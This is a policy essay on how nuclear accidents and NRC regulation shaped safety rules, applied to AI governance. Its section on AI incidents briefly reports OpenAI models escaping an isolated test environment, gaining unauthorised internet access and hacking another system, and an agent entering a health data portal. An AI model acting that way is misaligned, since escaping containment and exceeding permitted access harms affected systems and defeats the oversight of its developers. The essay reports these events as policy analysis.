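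A party that did put AI first would need at least 5% of the vote in Germany, and it would have to win voters from parties that already have positions on jobs, privacy and children's safety. The Greens had an easier start, because local groups with members, leaders and a single clear demand had been forming around proposed reactor sites for years. Even a party that succeeded might get less from a coalition deal than the Greens did. The German parliament could close the country's reactors, but American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. A European government can ban the sale of those models at home but can't stop their development abroad.

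## What does an accident change, and for how long?

Political parties can ignore a danger for years if raising it wins them no votes, but a serious accident can force them to respond within days. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studies how this happens by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

Birkland calls such a shock a focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, and it either does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group. The public hears of the event at about the same time as policymakers, so the agencies and companies that usually control the subject have no chance to agree on an explanation first.

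### Why nuclear accidents differ from oil spills

Birkland measured news coverage and congressional hearings on each hazard, and classified what witnesses said at the hearings. After hurricanes, Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims, because few groups campaign for better preparation between storms. After each earthquake, an established community of scientists and engineers asked for more research and stronger buildings. No group lobbied in defense of either hazard.

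Congress argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for damage from the oil industry's spills. Then the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and television showed seabirds covered in oil. The public could see the harm and knew which company's ship had caused it. In August 1990 Congress passed the final version of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it in either house. The act made spillers liable for more of the cost and began phasing out single-hulled tankers.

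Nuclear accidents mobilised both the industry and its opponents. By 1979 the two sides had been fighting for about ten years, and the accident at Three Mile Island left no visible damage outside the plant to settle their argument. Opponents said the accident proved that a serious one could happen, while supporters said the containment building had worked and nobody had died. Congress passed no nuclear law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

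The polls fit Birkland's account. *Resources* suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already thought of nuclear power. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of Americans who were neutral about the anti-nuclear movement fell by nine percentage points, but the share who sympathised with it rose by only four.

Birkland's nuclear evidence comes from very few accidents, so it can't establish a general pattern. Counting congressional hearings also misses much of what Three Mile Island changed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could write new rules without waiting for Congress.

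### Five days in Pennsylvania

The Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the valve then stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. They thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which left the core uncovered.

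Two days later the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave. The NRC's chairman then worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and newspapers repeated the warning in their headlines. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The bubble could not have exploded, because the vessel contained too little oxygen.

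The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation from the accident, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. In May a team from three federal agencies projected about one additional cancer death among everyone within fifty miles. But people could not have known at the time that the dose would be so small, and the plant's owner had given them little reason to trust its assurances. In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60% called the company's information "totally useless". J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2019) reports that 57% found Thornburgh's information useful, and the same share found the NRC's useful.

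Many Americans had just seen a similar accident in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, which opened twelve days before the real one. In one scene, an expert warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Journalists covering the real accident repeatedly compared it to the film. The film must have made the danger easier to imagine, but nobody can separate its effect on public opinion from the effects of the evacuation and the frightening news reports.

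The accident also upset the government's plans. Less than 24 hours before it began, President Jimmy Carter had met members of Congress to discuss how to encourage new reactors, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Blow to Carter scheme*.

### Support for reactors fell, then partly recovered

The Harris polls on building more nuclear plants show how quickly the public reacted:

| Date of poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
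|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Supporters of nuclear power regained most of their lead within five months, then lost it again in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. The report may have caused the second drop by putting Three Mile Island back in the news, though the polls can't prove it. By January, supporters' lead was about half what it had been before the accident.

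People's views on safety changed much less. In a Harris poll the week after the accident, 30% said nuclear plants were "not so safe", two points more than in October 1978. Opposition to a local plant also hardly changed, since most people had already been against one.

Opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, but Three Mile Island may not have been the main reason. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa links much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and sees little effect from Chernobyl. His view of Chernobyl there is hard to reconcile with his 2001 article, which says the accident turned ambivalence into firm opposition. Polls from 1986 differ too much to settle the matter. According to the NRC, one poll found 78% of Americans opposed to new plants in May, while in another series opposition rose only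 from 43% to 49%.

After the emergency was over, local residents' approval of how the government had managed the accident fell from 69% in April 1979 to 32% the following March. In between, the NRC published embarrassing transcripts of its crisis meetings, and two official inquiries severely criticised the agency.

That March the NRC held public meetings about its plan to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. Residents shouted "liar" and "murderer" at its staff. Thornburgh then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of the industry, for advice. The group agreed that the release would not endanger anyone's health, and Thornburgh supported the plan. This seems to have calmed many residents, and the release went ahead that summer without serious trouble.

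### The inquiry and the licensing pause

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed a commission to investigate it. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided choosing anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission had six months, took more than 150 depositions, and reported on 30 October 1979.

Before Three Mile Island, regulators and companies had worried mostly about large pipes breaking. The commission that investigated the accident found that poor operator training, a confusing control room and ignored warnings had let a small fault grow into a serious one. In 1977 a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator there stopped the leak in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had properly alerted other plants.

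The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island made 44 recommendations and called for "fundamental changes" in the NRC's organisation and attitudes. It said the industry needed to change too, if the companies it had studied were typical. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission's members. This disappointed opponents of nuclear power, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said the report had "no teeth".

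Carter's staff endorsed 38 of the recommendations. They rejected replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly because no important members of Congress supported it. They also worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown would use anti-nuclear feeling against Carter in the 1980 primaries. But oil prices had risen and drivers had feared petrol shortages that summer, so giving up a source of energy was politically risky too. In December Carter called nuclear power a "last resort" but refused to abandon it or support a long moratorium.

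The NRC had already stopped issuing licences while it worked out what to change. Carter supported the pause and asked the agency to end it within six months. The NRC allowed new plants to load fuel and run at low power from February 1980, and issued the first full-power licence since the accident in August. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, did not restart until 1985.

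Some of the safety rules directly addressed what had gone wrong. The NRC required control rooms to show more clearly what was happening inside the reactor, raised standards for operators and connected every plant to NRC headquarters by a dedicated telephone line. It created an office to study faults at running plants, so that another warning like the one at Davis-Besse would not be missed. It also required an approved evacuation plan for new operating licences. The companies set up their own inspectorate.

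The agency could act quickly because it already had legal authority and, in some cases, programmes it could expand. For example, it had begun stationing inspectors permanently at plants in 1977, and extended this to every site after the accident.

Nuclear plants also became more reliable. In the 1970s they typically produced power 50% to 60% of the time, compared with about 70% a decade later. Walker's *Three Mile Island* attributes part of this improvement to technical and management reforms after the accident. But for companies with half-built plants, the new rules mainly raised costs.

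### Did countries react to the fallout from Chernobyl?

Three Mile Island affected public opinion differently from country to country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found that opposition to nuclear power increased greatly in Canada and Sweden but changed very little in Japan and West Germany. Opposition may have fallen slightly in France, although 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic.

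Chernobyl is a better test because it spread radiation across most of Europe in the spring of 1986. If governments had responded mainly to physical danger, the countries that received the most fallout should have changed their policies the most. The table gives estimates of the average dose a person in each country would receive from the accident over fifty years (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988, *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*).

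| Country | Average dose in millisieverts | Nuclear policy after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.11 | Kept all 12 reactors running until 1999 |
| West Germany | 0.95 | No national phase-out law until 2002 |
| Italy | 0.91 | Voted against nuclear power in 1987; last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Switzerland | 0.72 | Voted in 1990 for a ten-year halt to new plants |
| Britain | 0.26 | Approved a new reactor in 1987 |
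| Netherlands | 0.23 | Postponed a decision on two new plants |
| France | 0.22 | Continued building |

All these doses are small. The Swedish figure is about what a person living near Three Mile Island receives from natural sources in a year. The doses are also poor predictors of national policy. Italy and West Germany received almost the same average dose, but only Italy soon gave up its reactors. The Netherlands postponed its new plants, while France, with nearly the same dose, kept building.

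Fallout is a better predictor of public opinion. Hohenemser and Renn found a clear tendency for opposition to nuclear power to rise more in countries that received higher doses, which they considered a surprisingly rational response. Opposition rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland but only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. There were exceptions, such as Greece, where opposition rose about as much as in Finland although the average dose was little more than half as large.

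In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak studied protest instead of opinion and reached a different conclusion. They collected reports of anti-nuclear protests from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper in each of four countries. After Chernobyl, the number of protests rose sharply in West Germany and slightly in France and Switzerland, but did not change in the Netherlands. They point out that nobody could reliably compare national doses at the time, because fallout varied so much within countries and officials knew so little in the first weeks.

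They explain this by the political fight already under way in West Germany. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant under construction at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, which would have reprocessed used fuel. The West German movement had organisers, a specific target and growing support from the Social Democrats. In France, the movement had dwindled after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every large party still supported reactors.

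Government advice differed as well. Parents in the German town of Kehl had to keep their children off the grass, while officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg declared lettuces much like those in Kehl harmless. The historian Kalmbach finds that later arguments about Chernobyl in Britain and France had little in common, even though the two countries received comparable fallout and their officials gave the public similar reassurances.

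Earlier conflict over nuclear power explains how much people protested after the accident better than it explains what governments did. West Germany had the most protest of the four countries, but its national government did not change its nuclear policy, though one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, refused to license an experimental reactor at Kalkar. The Dutch hardly protested, but their government postponed its new plants because an election was weeks away. That quick concession also left the Dutch movement with little to protest against.

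These differences may also be partly due to how much each country already relied on nuclear power. Italy had few reactors to give up, whereas France and Sweden depended on theirs for a large share of their electricity. There are too few countries to tell how much this mattered compared with earlier political conflict.

### Fukushima brought forward existing disputes

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led to stricter safety requirements worldwide. National policy on whether to use nuclear power varied much more, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies*. Most countries with reactors kept the policies they had. *The Fukushima Explosion and Comparative Nuclear Energy Policy* compares six cases and finds major changes in Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan but not in the United States, India or France.

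The places that changed policy after the Fukushima accident already had open disputes about nuclear power. Italy's government wanted to build reactors again, and opponents had collected enough signatures for a referendum before the accident. In June 2011, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Swiss companies had applied to build new plants, so the government had pending applications it could halt. In Taiwan, the two main parties had fought over a fourth nuclear plant for more than ten years. Germany reversed its policy only months after its parliament had voted to extend the lives of its reactors.

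American regulators responded to the Fukushima accident by requiring plants to prepare for a long loss of power, but they also licensed two new reactors in Georgia eleven months after it. Japan closed its whole fleet for a time but didn't ban nuclear power. The government created a new regulator in 2012 and kept reactors shut until they met stricter standards. The first to meet them restarted in August 2015.

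### What an accident needs to produce a rule

An accident is more likely to lead to a binding rule if people can see the harm and know whom to blame. It also helps if organised groups are pressing for change, a proposal is ready, and someone with the power to adopt it is willing to. The *Exxon Valdez* spill met all these conditions. Three Mile Island caused no visible injuries, but the NRC had the power to act, and the accident shocked the agency's own experts.

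Not every condition has to be met. Italian voters, for example, used a referendum to bypass an unwilling government. These conditions also summarize cases whose outcomes are already known, so they may look more reliable than they are. Newer events in AI provide a small test of them.

### Chatbot deaths led to laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with one of its companion chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death. The following month, parents testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children.

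A California senator had already introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October as SB 243. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might effectively ban children from using chatbots.

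Almost every condition for a rule was in place. The victims were identifiable people whose grieving parents blamed particular companies, and child-safety groups had long experience of lobbying. Legislators from both parties could support the cause without taking a position on AI in general. Causation was the one weak point, because a suicide usually has several causes. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so no jury decided how far its chatbot was responsible, but the legislature could act without a verdict.

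In November 2025 Character.AI went further than California's law and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company can reverse this decision at any time, but the lawsuits gave it a strong reason not to.

The child-safety laws address the harm that led to them. They don't require anyone to test whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Similarly, the NRC's new rules after Three Mile Island were strongest on the faults that had caused the accident.

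### Other warnings led mainly to company measures

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It acted before any public disaster, and no law required it to. Such caution could prevent harm, but it also leaves legislators without an accident to respond to.

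On 21 July that year, OpenAI disclosed a more alarming event. It was the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, gaining unauthorised internet access and hacking into another system, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank's website carries later work on the incident alongside *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for less than two weeks after a research model gained limited internet access.

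| Event | Main response by early December 2026 | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to companion chatbots | Safety duties in California's SB 243 | Law |
| | Federal demand for information from seven companies | Order |
| | Character.AI's limits on users under 18 | Company's own measure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release | Company's own measure |
| OpenAI models' escape from testing | Proposals in Congress to let the government stop dangerous models | No new federal law |
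| OpenAI's September incident | Temporary pause in training | Company's own measure |

The escape from testing met several of the conditions. OpenAI was clearly responsible, advocates were organised, and members of Congress soon had bills. But the harm was to computer systems, so there were no pictures like those of oil-soaked birds, and President Trump dismissed the new warnings about AI. In October the White House told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. This is the closest thing to a federal order on frontier safety, but the White House was also under other pressures, so it is unclear how much the incidents contributed.

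The OpenAI pause resembles the NRC's licensing pause only in that work stopped while somebody looked for faults. In 1979 a public agency decided when companies could start operating new plants, whereas OpenAI, whose own model had caused the problem in 2026, decided for itself when to resume.

An accident's effect also depends on who reveals it. Thousands of people fled from Three Mile Island in front of television cameras, so its owner could not control what the public heard for long. An AI company may be the only one that knows what its model did, and can study an incident before telling anyone. California's SB 53 limits this delay by requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but a report to the state does not necessarily alarm the public.

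### Would AI have a Chernobyl moment?

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security warned in March 2025 that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology. They argue in Just Security (2025) that a backlash would lead to rules that stifle innovation and let China get ahead. To prevent this, they want the government to test advanced models, collect incident reports and agree with companies in advance on how to handle a crisis.

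To support the warning, they write that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that after Chernobyl countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants. These associations can't show that the accidents caused the whole decline. American orders had already collapsed by 1975, and many countries faced weak demand and expensive credit in the years between the accidents. The researchers also write that nearly two thirds of Americans opposed nuclear power in 1984, but Rosa attributes the rise in opposition largely to nuclear weapons.

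The proposals are sensible even if the figures are exaggerated. The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is a good argument for collecting incident reports, since a better reporting system might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But a backlash need not be harmful. American reactors ran more reliably after 1979, and the country kept its existing plants.

Some people who want stricter AI rules hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten the public but not a catastrophe, and look to Three Mile Island for lessons on how to prepare for one. The history supports having proposals and allies ready, since in California and Italy the proposals existed before the events that helped them succeed.

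A dangerous event may not attract much public attention. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It damaged the industry's image but caused far less alarm than the Three Mile Island accident did in 1979. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed the near miss at Davis-Besse.

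Another objection is that AI may never have an accident as distinct as a meltdown. It could do harm through millions of biased decisions or lost jobs, without a single event that everyone notices. Even a sudden disaster might be hard to attribute. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, people could blame the criminals, the developer, or the hospital for its poor security, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

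Chernobyl partly answers this objection, because most of its harm was also invisible and spread across many countries. Hohenemser and Renn cite a projection of about 13,000 cancer deaths in Europe outside the Soviet Union over fifty years, though some experts thought there might be none. Nobody could have distinguished those deaths from the far larger number of cancer deaths with other causes. People were frightened anyway, because they knew which reactor had exploded and when.

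Diffuse harm can produce a focusing event if it has an obvious source. A large cyberattack that investigators traced to one model would qualify, and a model that escaped and did serious damage might too. Gradual job losses probably would not, so people worried about them would have to rely on elections and ordinary campaigning.

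## How much do regulators decide for themselves?

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made most of its new rules without a new law from Congress. It could do this because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public's health and safety but lets the agency decide how much protection is adequate. If the public, the industry or the president persuades the agency to change its mind, companies can face very different requirements under the same law.

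The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), at first used this freedom to help the industry. In 1955 one of its commissioners worried that regulation could leave nuclear power "killed aborning", according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a group that promotes new energy technology. The next year the AEC let a company start building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, even though the AEC's own advisory committee did not have enough information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. A cooling problem later melted two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped.

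### Why companies do what the licensing staff ask

To get a licence, a company submits a long safety analysis that describes the plant, the accidents it must survive and the calculations meant to show that it would. The agency's engineers reply with questions, and an independent advisory committee examines the larger issues. Opponents can challenge the evidence at a public hearing. The company can't build the plant, or later run it, until the agency approves.

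This gives the staff a lot of power even when no rule covers the point in dispute. A company can argue with a request, but it pays interest on its loans while it does. If a modification costs $5 million and a month's delay costs $10 million, the company will usually make the modification, even if its engineers think it is useless.

Similarly, each of the agency's official guides describes one acceptable method of meeting a regulation but is not legally binding, so a company may propose another. The company then has to prove that its method is good enough, which takes time, so most companies follow the guide. The increase from 21 guides in 1971 to 143 in 1978 therefore had nearly the same effect as adding binding rules, although Congress voted on none of the guides.

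Inspectors could also add requirements. In 1994 several utilities hired the consultancy Towers Perrin to study the NRC. Towers Perrin concluded that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often asked for more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41% reported retribution from the NRC for refusing a request. That figure may be too high, since the utilities paid for the study and employed the people who answered. But the NRC's inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors and their supervisors had no clear idea how to focus on the problems that mattered most for safety.

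### How low is "reasonably achievable"?

Radiation limits leave room for judgement too. Reactor owners must stay under a maximum dose and also keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard known as ALARA. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so even a dose under the maximum carries some risk. Nobody can reduce the dose to zero, so someone has to decide when a further reduction costs too much.

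In 1975 the NRC told power companies to add equipment to reduce radioactive releases from their plants as long as it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem could be one person receiving one rem or a thousand people receiving a thousandth of a rem each. A filter that prevented 50 person-rem a year would be compulsory if it cost $40,000 a year and optional if it cost $60,000. If the NRC had chosen $2,000, the $60,000 filter would have been compulsory too, with no change in the law or in the evidence about radiation.

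### An earthquake fault at Diablo Canyon

A backfit is a new safety requirement for a plant that already has a licence or is under construction. It usually costs more than the same requirement would in a new design, because workers may have to tear out what they have just built.

Pacific Gas & Electric began building the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast in 1968. The AEC had accepted a design that could withstand shaking of 0.4 g, or four tenths of the acceleration of gravity. In 1971 two oil-company geologists published evidence of a fault a few miles offshore. The US Geological Survey advised that the fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. In 1976, when most of the first reactor was already built, the NRC's staff told the company to show that the plant could withstand 0.75 g.

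The company recalculated the stresses throughout the plant and strengthened its structures, pipes and equipment. Opponents argued at the hearings that even the new standard was too weak, but they lost. In September 1981 the NRC granted a licence for low-power tests, while police were arresting about 1,900 people who had tried to blockade the site.

Within days the company found a mistake in its earthquake calculations. The plant's two reactors are mirror images, and engineers had used the drawing for one to work out the stresses on supports in the other. The NRC suspended the licence that November and required an independent review of the design. The first reactor went into commercial service in May 1985, nine years after the agency raised the standard.

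The NRC caused part of this delay and the company caused the rest. The protesters had alarmed far more people than the geologists had, but they did not stop the plant for long. The blockade may have made the NRC more careful about the wrong drawings, though an agency could hardly have ignored such a mistake at a plant beside an active fault.

### Did regulators respond to fear or to experience?

Longstreth and colleagues blame a "climate of fear" for an increase in licensing hearings with a major intervention, from one in 1966 to nine in 1970. But they also report that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s, so much of the increase may reflect the larger number of reactors. The agency's staff grew by only half over the same period, which would have slowed reviews even if nobody had objected. Longstreth and colleagues put the average wait for a construction permit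 at 37 months in 1970, while Benson gives an average of 14 months for permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though both accounts show reviews getting longer.

Regulators had plenty of reasons from experience to add requirements. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry showed that one fire could disable both a safety system and its backup, because their cables ran close together. The NRC issued new guidance in 1976 and a binding rule in 1980. The rule required owners to put fire barriers between such cables or keep them at least 20 feet apart, with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment.

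The limits on radioactive releases that the AEC proposed in 1971 were the requirement most clearly meant to reassure the public. They were also one of the cheapest, because most plants already met them or nearly did, even though they were much lower than the old limits. The earthquake and fire requirements cost far more, and both followed discoveries that engineers would have had to take seriously even without an anti-nuclear movement. These examples suggest that experience explains more of the expensive requirements than fear does, but they are too few to show whether this is true across all 143 guides.

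Public pressure probably had more effect on how much uncertainty regulators would accept. In 1956 the AEC let construction of Fermi 1 begin despite its advisers' doubts. By 1972, when the AEC opened the hearings on emergency cooling, critics were watching, and it was much less able to approve reactors before settling such doubts.

### The cost test of 1985

Regulation became stricter again after Three Mile Island. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the NRC's constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their reactors safely.

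The AEC had adopted a rule to limit backfits in 1970, but its staff, and later the NRC's, seldom applied it. In 1985 the NRC replaced it with a stricter rule that required the staff to show, before ordering a backfit, that it would bring a "substantial increase" in safety that justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1987 because it might let the agency weigh costs even when deciding what counted as adequate protection. The NRC reissued the rule the next year, specifying that costs could not be considered in those decisions. The agency also doesn't have to weigh costs before ordering a plant to meet rules that already apply to it.

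The following example, with invented figures, shows why many backfits fail the test. Suppose a new pump would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident at one reactor by 1 in 100,000, that such an accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem, and that the reactor will run for another 30 years. The pump would prevent an average of

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 5,000,000 × 30 = 1,500 person-rem.

At $1,000 per person-rem, the benefit is worth $1.5 million, so a $10 million pump fails the test. But if engineers estimate that the pump cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $15 million and the pump passes. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so the test still depends heavily on the engineers' judgement.

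The exception for adequate protection also leaves room for judgement. In March 2012, in response to the Fukushima accident a year earlier, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power. It called this necessary for adequate protection, so the order did not have to pass the cost test. The staff then responded to the same accident by recommending filters for the emergency vents of 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The filters did not pass the cost test on quantified costs and benefits alone, and the commissioners decided not to require them.

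Congress can influence these judgements without changing the law, because it controls the NRC's budget. In 1998, after years of complaints from utilities, Senator Pete Domenici threatened the agency with deep cuts. Two years later it introduced an inspection system that relied more on measures of a plant's performance and gave owners more freedom in how they met the standards.

### The industry's own inspectors

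Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. They acted without a federal order, although the Kemeny Commission soon endorsed the idea (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). INPO now has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

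About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, checks maintenance and training, and compares what it sees with the best plants in the country. INPO then rates the plant and discusses the rating with the company's chief executive. At yearly meetings, chief executives have also seen how their plants compare with everyone else's. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, NRC chair Ho Nieh calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

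Bad results can cost money, because insurers use INPO's standards to help decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so owners also profit from avoiding mistakes. Camacho reports that MIT researchers found in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's, though, because both began pressing plants to improve at about the same time.

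In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why competent companies would put up with this. After Three Mile Island, even utilities with excellent records suffered from the licensing pause and the loss of public trust. Another serious accident anywhere could have done even more damage, so every owner had a reason to care how the worst one ran its reactors. They also had a financial reason, because since 1975 federal law has required all reactor owners to help pay compensation if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's private insurance covers.

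Rees also thought that INPO's influence depended on the government. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner to fix it. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the company's board that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's president and its chairman soon left.

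The institute keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. A consumer group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. The public therefore has to trust that the system works. Ratings that other executives see may shame a company into improving, but they don't help people who live near the plant judge it.

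INPO also cannot make a company join. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some thought its methods suited large, conventional plants better than small ones, and a former NRC official said newcomers tended to see it as more red tape. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, became a full member that July. An accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt every older company, whether or not the start-up had joined.

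### Loosening the rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". It gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor. Trump also told the NRC to review all its regulations and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing and make the agency's mission statement reflect the benefits of nuclear power.

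The NRC has also lost some of its independence. Since February 2025, the White House budget office has reviewed its regulations. In June that year, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The Department of Energy also created a way for companies to build test reactors with its approval and without an NRC licence. In October 2025, the two agencies agreed that the NRC will concentrate on new risks if it later reviews a design the department has approved.

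By July 2026 the NRC was working on more than 25 new rules in response to the order. Nieh also plans to reduce inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. That argument is risky if Rees was right that the industry's own inspectors were most effective when companies also feared the NRC's.

The government argues that caution also does harm. In the order, Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without considering what the country loses when it has too little nuclear power. A companion order mentions "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and sets a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Supporters can also point out that slow reactor reviews may prolong the use of coal, which kills people through air pollution every year.

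Guerra and Khlaaf object to nearly all of this in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that an 18-month limit is arbitrary when a design has no safety record, and that the Energy and Defense departments have an interest in building quickly. They defend the linear no-threshold model as the consensus of the main international bodies on radiation, which have examined the alternatives and found too little evidence for them. They also say the public would bear more risk so that AI companies could have more electricity.

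Their criticism of the deadline is stronger for new designs, where reviewers may find unexpected problems, than for copies of a reactor that the NRC has already examined and companies have built. A deadline can also lead the NRC to refuse an application quickly instead of approving it carelessly, though a president who wants many new reactors is unlikely to welcome refusals.

Studies can't clearly show whether radiation doses below about 100 millisieverts, roughly thirty years of natural background radiation, cause cancer. Trump's order treats that uncertainty as a reason to abandon the model, while international bodies treat it as a reason to keep a cautious one. The order's critics have the stronger argument, because failing to detect a small risk doesn't show that the risk is zero. But the standard already takes cost into account, so the government could make it less burdensome by changing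 how inspectors apply it, without deciding that low doses are harmless.

Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing and a review of the value of ALARA, but they warn against too much change at once because staff and companies need years to learn new procedures, so sweeping reform can slow an agency down. They also fear that the public will lose confidence in the NRC, which could revive the political fights that delayed reactors in the 1970s. Confidence would fall fastest if an accident followed a rushed approval.

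### Who could do this for AI?

No American agency has similar power over AI models, because Congress has passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. But companies give it access by agreement, and it can't order them to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and focused it more on national security and competition with other countries.

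In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave much of the work to government agencies. It assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special attention. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars using the section that sets it up to create a compulsory licence for new models.

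The administration has also considered letting the industry regulate itself under government supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that officials were studying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A draft order for a similar AI body stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

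In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The phrase "morally binding" implies that violating the accord is not illegal.

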